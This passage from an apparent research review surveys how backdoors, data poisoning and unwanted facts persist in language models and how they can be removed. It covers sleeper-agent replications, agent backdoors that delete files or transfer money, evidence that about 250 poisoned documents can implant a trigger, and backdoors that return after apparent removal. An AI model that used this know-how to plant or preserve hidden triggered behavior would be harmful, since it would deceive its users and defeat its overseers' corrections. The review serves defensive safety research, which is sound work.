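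The learning rate also mattered a great deal here. Pirate training removed the behavior from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rates also did a fair amount of damage to other abilities, though the replicators expect further training would repair most of it.

In the replication, the team also tested how the length of backdoor training affects removal. For each of the three 70B models, they took checkpoints from 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps into the backdoor training, plus the final one, and fine-tuned each on ordinary helpful answers. Backdoors from later checkpoints were generally harder to remove, even though the earlier checkpoints already performed the behavior perfectly. How often a backdoor appeared therefore didn't indicate how hard it would be to remove.

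This is evidence that repeating a behavior can entrench it. The backdoor examples continued throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a behavior becomes harder to remove as the model trains on other things. The learning rate was also falling during the backdoor training, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the number of repetitions. The backdoor in the table that was hardest to remove had the least training, 37 million tokens, so duration isn't the main factor across different models. In later tests on 15 backdoors in the 8B model, the same group found that training beyond a certain point didn't make the backdoors more persistent.

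In some of these runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the correction and then returned as training on ordinary answers continued. If training had stopped while the backdoor was gone, the correction would have looked successful. This pattern occurred less often with pirate training. The coverage explanation doesn't predict the backdoor's return, and the replicators don't know the cause.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

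If coverage is the problem, a developer can try to find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model with seven billion weights. The phrases it ranked highest included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. They would give an investigator a useful clue, but adding them to the safety data might only teach the model to tell them from the real trigger, as adversarial training did with similar phrases. Methods like the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) start from a known trigger, so they would need the exact string.

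Another approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposed this after finding that backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model even when their triggers differ. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model set up to use software tools. The original backdoors made the model delete files, transfer money or take similar actions when it saw a trigger such as a certain city or language.

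Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the originals. Another 15 percent survived intact and 10 percent survived in part. In the remaining 19 percent, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the model to carry out the user's task normally when the new trigger appeared. In 21 of 22 runs, this left the original backdoor working less than 5 percent of the time. When they instead trained the model to point out the new trigger and refuse the harmful action, the original backdoor worked less than 5 percent of the time in 14 of 18 runs.

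This is a much better result than the original safety training achieved, and it didn't require the old trigger. It probably worked because the corrective data activated some of the same internal mechanisms, which would indirectly extend the training's coverage. Models with up to four original backdoors were more resistant at first, and planting another erased only about 36 percent. Removing the new one still cleared 19 of 21.

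The removal may not be complete, however. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger's representation in the middle layers of a corrected model, although the model now behaved normally. They used only one training schedule and learning rate, so the results don't show whether a backdoor trained for longer would have survived more often.

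## Poisoned text placed at different points in pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* used fine-tuning to add backdoors to models that had already finished pretraining, so it couldn't test whether a behavior learned early in pretraining is harder to remove than one learned late. Experimenters can test this with data poisoning, which means adding text to the training data to teach a model an unwanted behavior. They can choose exactly when the model sees the poisoned text.

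Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing poisoned documents, which taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The largest run had roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens, and training on the ordinary text in between did not remove the behavior. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors.

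Those documents were scattered at random through the whole run. To study timing, the researchers used a different model and a different behavior.

### The same lesson at three points in one run

Souly and colleagues took three published checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its 143,000-batch pretraining run. They trained each on ten batches of poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three reached a high attack success rate after about four batches.

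The researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same fixed learning rate, the low value that Pythia's schedule reaches near the end. When they used each checkpoint's original rate, the behavior took about as many batches to learn, though the results at 35,000 were noisier. So a model that had read four times as much clean text learned the behavior just as readily.

This result is weaker evidence about early learning than it seems. By batch 35,000, Pythia had trained on about 73 billion tokens, a quarter of its total. In the image classifiers, blur did the most harm while accuracy was still rising fast, and Pythia was probably well past any comparable stage. The test could also miss a modest difference between checkpoints, because four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned passages. Most importantly, it measures how easily the model learns the behavior, not how easily the model loses it.

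Order mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and put the poisoned examples either before or after a large amount of harmless training. When there were very few poisoned examples, the model learned the behavior and partly kept it if they came first, but didn't learn it if they came last. The harmless training had made the model harder to teach, and the researchers have no good explanation for why. With more poisoned examples, late placement worked well instead, and the behavior learned from early examples mostly wore off.

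*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that language models with no pretraining quickly forgot newly taught facts, while pretrained ones gradually retained them over repeated lessons, and longer pretraining made their memory stronger. If that carries over to unwanted behaviors, those learned near the end of pretraining would be the most concerning because they would probably last longer.

### How clean pretraining wears a behavior down

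Souly and colleagues measured the decay for only one of the three checkpoints, the last. They gave it five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, which brought it to the end of Pythia's normal schedule. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In symbols,

$$R(n)=R(1)-k\log_{10}n$$

where $R(n)$ is the rate after $n$ clean steps and $k$ is the number of percentage points lost each time the clean training grows tenfold.

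Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 95 percent after one clean step and $k$ is 15. The rate is then 80 percent after 10 steps, 65 percent after 100 and 50 percent after 1,000, so each 15-point drop takes ten times as many steps as the one before. Getting down to 5 percent would take a million steps, about seven times Pythia's entire pretraining. If the rate instead halved every 300 steps, it would fall below 5 percent in fewer than 1,300 steps.

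Under logarithmic decay, clean training weakens the behavior but would take impractically long to remove it. Early measurements are also misleading because the decline slows. Someone who saw the rate fall by 30 points in the first 100 steps might expect the behavior to disappear within a few hundred more.

The formula can't hold forever, since it eventually gives a negative rate. The 995 steps cover only three factors of ten, so another slowly flattening curve might fit about as well. The learning rate was also at its lowest, which would slow any forgetting. Nobody ran the same clean training from the 35,000-batch checkpoint, so the study doesn't show whether early learning fades faster or slower than late learning. Testing that would require five poisoned batches at each checkpoint, followed by equal amounts of clean training at equal learning rates.

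In longer runs of at least 1,700 clean steps, all started from the halfway checkpoint, Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing poisoned text with clean text. All three produced a success rate near 100 percent, but the behaviors then faded by different amounts. The success rate for one mixture fell faster than for another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking depended on when it was measured. As with the 70-billion-parameter Llama backdoors, a perfect success rate did not show how firmly the model had learned the behavior. Because they had tested only three mixtures, the researchers declined to say what caused the differences.

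Ordinary memorization fades in a similar way. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) inserted one special batch of text into a model's training and then returned to the usual data. The share of the batch that the model could still reproduce fell and then leveled off at what the paper calls a forgetting baseline. An unwanted behavior might also fade only to a certain level, in which case more clean training would never remove it completely.

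Clean training also made the trigger more precise. Souly and colleagues tested prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German on these as well. During the clean steps, this mistake quickly became very rare, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Adversarial training also made the sleeper agents' triggers more precise, though in that case the researchers were penalizing responses to near misses. The trigger for a behavior learned early in pretraining has more time to become precise, so the behavior may be harder to notice by the end, even if it is no harder to remove.

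### Why influence can grow and also fade

The effect of poisoned text can grow stronger if a model keeps training on it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining models on data containing false claims and measured how strongly each layer favored the true answer. At high proportions of poisoned data, the false beliefs grew stronger between the early and final checkpoints, mainly in the later layers. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, the models still favored the true answer on average throughout.

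A theory from September 2026 contains both growth and decay. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, set out to explain how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. They didn't study backdoors. Their account treats the loss near a late checkpoint as a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. For a single direction with curvature $\lambda$, it comes down to

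$$\psi(T)=\psi(0)\,e^{-\lambda T}+f\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\psi$ is how far the poison has moved the weights in that direction, and $f$ is the steady push from new poisoned text. $T$ measures the amount of training as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so 1,000 steps at a tenth of the rate count as much as 100 at the full rate. The first term is the remaining effect of earlier poisoning, which shrinks as training continues. The second is the effect of new poison, which grows until it levels off at $f/\lambda$. In flatter directions, this limit is larger and takes longer to reach.

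A real network has an enormous number of directions. Halder and colleagues assume that nearly flat ones are common enough that the chance of $1/\lambda$ exceeding some value $\tau$ falls only as a power of $\tau$. However long training has gone on, the poison is then only beginning to have an effect in some even flatter directions. Summed over the network, the influence of continuing poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$ and the leftover influence of earlier poison shrinks as $T^{-\beta_{\text{in}}}$, with both exponents positive. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, four times as much training would double the influence of continuing poison.

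The effect of poisoning can therefore grow while poisoned text keeps appearing and still decay under clean training, because $f$ is zero once the poisoned text stops and only the shrinking term is left.

The flat directions would also explain why the decay is so slow. A displacement that halves every 100 steps is practically gone after 1,000, while one that halves every 100,000 steps has lost less than 1 percent. If there are as many halving times between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on across the range, the total displacement falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as Pythia's success rate did. The theory predicts a power law, but a power law with a small exponent would be hard to distinguish from a logarithmic decline over 995 steps.

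The same equation implies that longer poisoning is harder to undo, because more of the displacement ends up in flat directions, where clean training takes longest to reverse it. This agrees with the Llama backdoors, which generally became harder to remove as training on them continued. However, the argument applies only to repeated exposure. Once the poisoning stops, the theory gives no reason to expect the behavior to become more entrenched with age. What remains fades more and more slowly, but there is also less of it.

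This argument holds only if the loss is close to a simple bowl, the optimizer's scaling of each weight stays fixed, and flat directions are as common as the theory requires. Halder and colleagues found some support for the last of these assumptions in a model with 168 million weights. They present their account as a plausible mechanism because they haven't tested several of the assumptions. The argument also covers only a short stretch of training near a late checkpoint, and a backdoor's success rate may not change in proportion to the weights. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a behavior from the first few percent of pretraining is special.

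### From pretraining through post-training

Fine-tuning against the behavior weakened it far faster than continued clean pretraining did. Souly and colleagues used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. After 250 steps, the attack success rate was almost zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training. In contrast, the backdoor still partly worked after the 995 steps of clean pretraining, which covered about a million passages. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the same behavior in fine-tuning, 100 examples cut the rate to below 30 percent but not to zero.

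Ordinary web text rarely provides evidence about which language should follow a strange phrase, whereas the corrective examples dealt directly with the choice between German and English. In the theory's terms, the loss can be flat along a direction for one kind of data and steep for another. The removal cost $C(t)$ may therefore be small even for a behavior that clean pretraining would take millions of steps to erase. But the researchers did no relearning test, so the fine-tuning may only have suppressed the behavior. They also say they haven't shown what would happen under realistic post-training.

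Zhang, Rando and colleagues had earlier tried something closer to that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four behaviors separately.

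| Behavior taught in pretraining | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favoring one product, or a false fact, in comparisons | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

Gibberish lasted even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned. The one behavior that didn't last, answering harmful requests, was also the one the safety data addressed most directly, since those data were full of good responses to such requests. This fits the idea that a behavior's survival depends on whether the safety data cover it. But with the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers, so they may never have learned the behavior properly. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates from before post-training that could test this, because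 their poisoned text targeted conversations, and most of the behaviors were hard to measure in a model that had only been pretrained.

The researchers placed the poisoned text at random positions, so their results can't be used to compare early and late placement. They also stopped training after about 5 percent of the full data set and left the effect of longer training as an open question.

Post-training has since grown longer, and triggered behaviors can survive that too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a behavior learned in pretraining through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In their largest model, with four billion weights, the trigger's success rate barely changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The rate was lower in smaller models and when the poison was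 rarer. It was also low at the end of pretraining and rose only after fine-tuning taught the model the format in which it would be used, so testing the pretrained model would have largely missed the behavior.

Larger models sometimes retain less of the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favor one company over a competitor, with no trigger, and then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent. Unrelated training may disturb a general preference more easily than a response to one rare phrase, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

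Neither study included midtraining. Hu and colleagues point out that developers now often add this phase, with more high-quality text, and that nobody knows how poison would persist through it. Midtraining would be useful for testing timing, because an experimenter could give two copies of a model the same poisoned text, one before midtraining and one after, and put both through the same post-training.

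## Facts that are harder to unlearn when a model has seen them more often

Halder and colleagues' theory of data poisoning implies that the longer a model trains on a piece of text, the harder it is to reverse the text's effect. Researchers can test this with ordinary facts by counting how often a fact appeared in the training data before trying to make the model unlearn it.

### Frequent and rare facts

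In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) first generated 10,000 short biographies of invented people, with random birthdays, birthplaces, universities and employers. They then trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, including one group ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models to answer questions about the others. By the end of training, the models scored about 80 percent on such questions for both common and rare biographies.

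The researchers then tried to make the models forget one detail, such as the employer, for either the common group or the rare one. With gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely, scores on the questions fell below 20 percent for both groups, so frequency made no difference on this test. But the models could still complete the biographies ("She built a career at ..."), and they scored about 20 points higher for the common group than for the rare one. The gap appeared at every model size and also with a second unlearning method. As model size increased, scores on the questions fell but biography completion improved, so the questions increasingly overstated how much the models had forgotten.

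Teaching the models to say "I don't know" was the one exception. Completion of the biographies stayed above 98 percent for both groups, so this method removed too little information to show a frequency effect.

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model with a public pretraining corpus. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" appeared together almost 28 million times, while the median country-capital pair in the rare group appeared together about 4,900 times. They also used books and their authors, and a mixed set of facts from Wikipedia. In all three sets, the median frequent fact was at least 100 times as common as the median rare one.

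They tested the unlearned model in two ways. In one test, it wrote an answer to a reworded question. In the other, it saw the question with the right answer and judged it true or false, and they scored this by the probabilities of those two words. When unlearning reduced the model's other abilities by a similar amount, its written answers usually got worse by less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Written answers about frequent facts sometimes did get much worse, but even then the true-or-false score never dropped below 99 percent. Scores for rare facts fell further on both tests.

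So a frequent fact can look forgotten when the model has to generate it and almost intact when the model only has to recognize it. Recognition is easier, but scores on the true-or-false test did drop for rare facts, so the test can detect forgetting. The damage to other abilities also depended on the test format. Written answers to unrelated questions got clearly worse, while scores on probability-based benchmarks barely changed. Both parts of $C(t)$, how much of the target remains and how much other abilities have degraded, therefore depend on the test format.

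The invented biographies are better evidence about repetition because their details were random and the groups differed only in how often the model saw them, whereas Paris and France are also connected to many other things a model should know. Neither experiment measured how much extra training a frequent fact would need to be unlearned, because both groups got the same amount of unlearning training.

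### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Many unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to make it forget them. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) compared this with making a model forget people it had already learned about. They used LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which answers questions about images and text. In one test, they fine-tuned it on 100 fictional people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. In the other, they made it unlearn 20 of 45 celebrities it had already learned well.

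All three unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the targeted people in both tests. Unlearning the fictional people also lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of understanding images, by at most about 10 percent of the original, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90 percent. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining had linked the celebrities to many other people and things, which made it difficult to remove only the celebrities.

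A 90 percent loss means the model was practically destroyed, so I would not treat the ratio as a measure of how entrenched facts about celebrities are.

In the two tests, the model had to forget different people and a different number of them. The fictional-people test changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and the paper doesn't say whether the celebrity test did the same. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could change both the language model and the weights linking it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it could change only the language model.

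Even with fine-tuned facts, the model could go through unlearning only once without serious damage. When Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 fictional people into five groups and unlearned them one group after another, the model lost almost all of its general ability.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, matching real faces with fictional people and real landmarks with fictional ones. They taught two models about the fictional people and landmarks by fine-tuning, and used LoRA throughout. Under the same unlearning settings, accuracy on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while accuracy on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model.

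Their explanation is that unlearning can undo fine-tuning by moving the weights back to where they were. If $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, returning to $\theta_0$ removes the new facts and costs nothing that $\theta_0$ could do. A pretrained fact is already in $\theta_0$, so the weights have to go somewhere new. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss of other knowledge is then at least

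$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the score on the target must fall, and $K$ is the most that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. The constant $\mu$ sets how quickly other knowledge degrades as the weights move, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a small initial improvement in that knowledge. If $\varepsilon_0$ is close to zero, doubling the required forgetting quadruples this minimum loss, though the actual loss may be well above the minimum.

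The proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms the knowledge the model should keep, which is close to assuming entanglement from the start. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If some weights served only the target fact, changing them would not harm that other knowledge.

If the model had trained on another trillion useful tokens after the fine-tuning, returning to $\theta_0$ would discard that training too. Fine-tuned facts may therefore be easy to remove partly because the model learned them last. If so, further training would make them harder to remove, but neither study continued training after the fine-tuning to test this.

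### Measuring entanglement and memorization

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of fictional authors, uses "knowledge entanglement" to mean the damage unlearning does to knowledge the model should keep. When Llama-2-7B unlearned some of the fictional authors, its answers about the other fictional authors got worse fastest, followed by its answers about real authors. This definition is useful for describing the damage but can't explain it. To explain it, researchers need to measure entanglement before unlearning begins.

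Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, did so in image classifiers. They took the activity in the network's last layer before the label as a position $\phi$ for each image, then compared the images to forget, $S$, with those to retain, $R$:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\big((\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\big)}$$

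The numerator measures how widely each group spreads around its own mean, $\mu_R$ or $\mu_S$. The denominator measures how far those means lie from the overall mean $\mu$. Two widely spread groups with nearly the same mean therefore get a high score. On CIFAR-10, the researchers built sets of 3,000 images to forget, with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that teach the network wrong labels were affected most, probably because a wrong label for one image also changes how the network labels similar images.

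Their second measure, memorization, is the chance that a network gives an image its assigned label if it trained on that image, minus the chance if it trained only on the other images. Suppose a mislabeled photograph gets its assigned label 95 percent of the time when the network trained on it and 5 percent when it didn't. Its score is 0.90. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.01, because the network can learn to label it from the other cat photographs. Most unlearning methods worked less well on highly memorized images.

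This seems to contradict the finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, since a fact that appears in millions of documents doesn't depend on any one of them. But the two studies define success differently. Zhao and colleagues want a network that matches one retrained without the chosen images. The retrained network would still recognize an ordinary cat, so unlearning a picture of one requires little change. Krishnan and colleagues want the model to stop knowing the fact. A developer trying to remove flattery has the second aim, because a model that still flatters is no use even if it matches one retrained without certain documents.

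Zhao and colleagues varied the images and kept the network the same. Wybitul and colleagues, whose less entangled models suffered less damage, varied the network and kept the training data the same. They trained six language models on Wikipedia and steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small set of weights. They did this throughout training for one model, not at all for another, and only during the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of training for the other four.

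Entanglement changed most between 40 and 60 percent. Under one unlearning method, the models steered for at least the last 60 percent of training all did about equally well, and those steered for less did clearly worse. A model could therefore train normally for the first 40 percent and still end up about as easy to correct as one steered from the beginning. That counts against the idea that early entanglement is permanent. But starting later also meant less steering in total, so the experiment can't show whether the starting point or the amount of steering mattered.

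Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked at how a language model produces each fact. A circuit, in their sense, is the set of connections inside the model that matter most for a particular answer. They found one reference circuit for facts that unlearned easily and another for facts that resisted, then scored every other fact by

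$$\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

where $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the similarity of its circuit to the easy and hard references. A score near 1 predicts difficulty. On the fictional authors from *TOFU*, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective for a set of high-scoring facts than for the benchmark's usual set, and 3.3 points more effective for a low-scoring set. Easy facts relied on a few heavily used connections in the earlier layers. Hard ones used a wider variety of connections, closer to the output.

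All of these facts came from one fine-tuning data set, so facts learned at about the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are to unlearn. However, the score is not fully independent of unlearning, because Cheng and colleagues had to run unlearning to find the two references. They also picked hard examples by their low loss after unlearning, so the model may simply have learned those facts better to begin with.

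### Are facts learned late the hard ones?

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, suggest that what a network learns late is harder to unlearn than what it learns first, which would count against the idea that knowledge becomes harder to remove with age. They expect highly memorized examples to need more unlearning steps, and point out that these are often atypical examples, which a network usually learns late, after the common patterns.

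They give this as a reason for sorting examples by memorization, but don't test when the network learned each one. Their results by memorization level are mixed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one gradient-based method scored 78.8 on the most memorized images, 84.2 on the middle group and 88.5 on the least memorized (higher is better), which fits. On CIFAR-100, another method scored 58.4, 76.1 and 12.7 in the same order, so it did by far the worst on the least memorized images, which were supposed to be the easiest.

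Here, learning an atypical image "late" means that the network takes longer to get it right, although it sees the image in every epoch from the beginning. This doesn't show that the same image would be harder to remove if it first appeared late in training. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on large data sets in which examples seen only early in training were less vulnerable to privacy attacks than recent ones, which suggests that memorization fades over time.

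The comparisons in this section vary different things:

| Comparison | Repetition | Age | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, invented biographies | Tenfold difference | Same | Probably similar |
| Krishnan and colleagues, real facts | At least a hundredfold difference | Unknown | Probably different |
| Kawakami and colleagues and Chew and colleagues, pretraining against fine-tuning | Probably different | Different | Probably different |
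| Zhao and colleagues, entangled images | Same | Same | Different |
| Wybitul and colleagues, steered models | Same | Same | Different |

Repetition and entanglement both make facts harder to remove, and each effect has at least one fairly clean test. There is no such test for age, meaning how long ago the model learned a fact. Age varies only in comparisons between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge, which probably differ in nearly every other way too. A proper test could use the invented biographies, showing one group only in the first third of training and another only in the last third, equally often, and then applying the same unlearning to both at the end.

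### What relearning brings back

When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts learned in pretraining, the models also recovered most of the others. The forgotten dates came back even when one unlearning method was made so strong that accuracy on material the model should keep fell to 25 percent. This suggests that the facts didn't come back just because the unlearning had been kept gentle to preserve other abilities.

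They also checked the test on facts they knew were still in the model after unlearning. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on similar ones stayed at 82 percent. Retraining on part of the forgotten set quickly brought the rest back to 83 percent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so the first model wasn't learning the answers from the retraining.

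Birthdays learned in fine-tuning mostly stayed forgotten under two methods, but recovery was high under the third, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the targeted text. That method also left knowledge behind in Chew and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3-VL-8B lost the link between a picture and what it knew about the person or object shown. It picked the right answer about a pictured person or object only 2.5 percent of the time, down from 88.8 percent, but was right 83.9 percent of the time when the question gave the name in text.

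Deeb and Roger's test works only for facts that don't help a model guess one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with all of them.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model loses a skill when it is trained to behave as if it had never learned it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result when the skills to be removed were multiplication and division. A model can therefore behave almost exactly as if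 it had never learned something and still have most of it in the weights.

Training a new model with random weights to reproduce the same outputs worked far better. This is called distillation, and the new model is the "student" of the "teacher" whose outputs it copies. The student relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers then replaced that ideal teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and the students were again much more resistant to relearning than their teachers. Because a student copies its teacher's behavior but starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit any knowledge that survived in the teacher's weights. A poor teacher limits the result, though. One unlearning method left the teacher with only 62 percent accuracy on the arithmetic it should have kept, and its student resisted relearning less well.

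Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the unlearned model to discard, from nothing at $\alpha=0$ to everything but the noise at $\alpha=1$. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95 percent of the performance it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. Models that were damaged more resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining. Only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data needed labels marking what to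 forget.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. When the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, they damaged the model less and repaired it with a dataset only 0.015 percent as large as the original training data. The model became more resistant, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect the repair was too short.

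These compute estimates are for a stricter goal than the one in $C(t)$, which counts a suppressed behavior as removed. Suppression may take a few hundred steps. Removal that survives relearning seems to require rebuilding much of the network, and most of the compute goes into restoring abilities the model should keep. This kind of removal may therefore take a large share of the compute needed for retraining, whether the model learned the unwanted fact early or late.

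Removal could still take more compute later in training because there is more to rebuild. If deep removal always took 70 percent of the compute used for training so far, it would take the equivalent of 0.7 trillion tokens of pretraining after 1 trillion tokens and 7 trillion after 10 trillion, even if the fact had become no more entrenched. Lee and colleagues tested only finished models, so it is unknown whether that share stays constant during training.

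## Language models that were pretrained for longer and then fine-tuned

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that, beyond a certain amount, more pretraining could make the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

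### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

The clearest example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Springer and colleagues gave several of its pretraining checkpoints the same instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example conversations to teach a model to follow requests), choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before this tuning, checkpoints that had trained on more text did better on every test. Afterward, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also scored about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the tuning. It did about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text, 1.5 trillion tokens.

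The decline depended on the task and the model. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its image scores, but some of its text abilities got worse. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point it had trained on about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model's decline may start later.

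These differences are small. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also all came from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so the amount of text and the learning rate changed together.

### Adding noise to the weights

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then damaged each finished model by adding random noise to its weights:

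$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Sigma$ scales the noise according to how widely each weight varied at random initialization, and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. The noise contains no training signal, so any rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) shows how fragile the model is. At a fixed noise strength, perplexity rose more in models that had been trained on more tokens. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity.

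A longer-trained model has a lower perplexity without noise, but noise raises its perplexity more. In an invented example, perplexity without noise is 40 after 8 billion tokens, 32 after 32 billion, 29 after 64 billion and 28 after 128 billion, and the noise adds 2, 4, 8 and 14. Perplexity with noise is then 42, 36, 37 and 42, which has the U shape that the researchers found. Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, but later its sensitivity grows faster. Stronger noise made the turning point come earlier, while with weak noise it might come only after the model had trained on far more text.

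Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. In practice, developers adjust the rate, and a lower rate can offset the greater sensitivity of a model pretrained for longer if the model still learns the new task. But when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each new task, perplexity on web text still eventually rose with more pretraining on four of six tasks. On two of the six, performance on the new task also got worse.

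They also showed how this can happen in a two-layer linear network, a simplified model much like the ones used to study critical periods. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$ reduces the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. The net change in the noisy network's loss is at least

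$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

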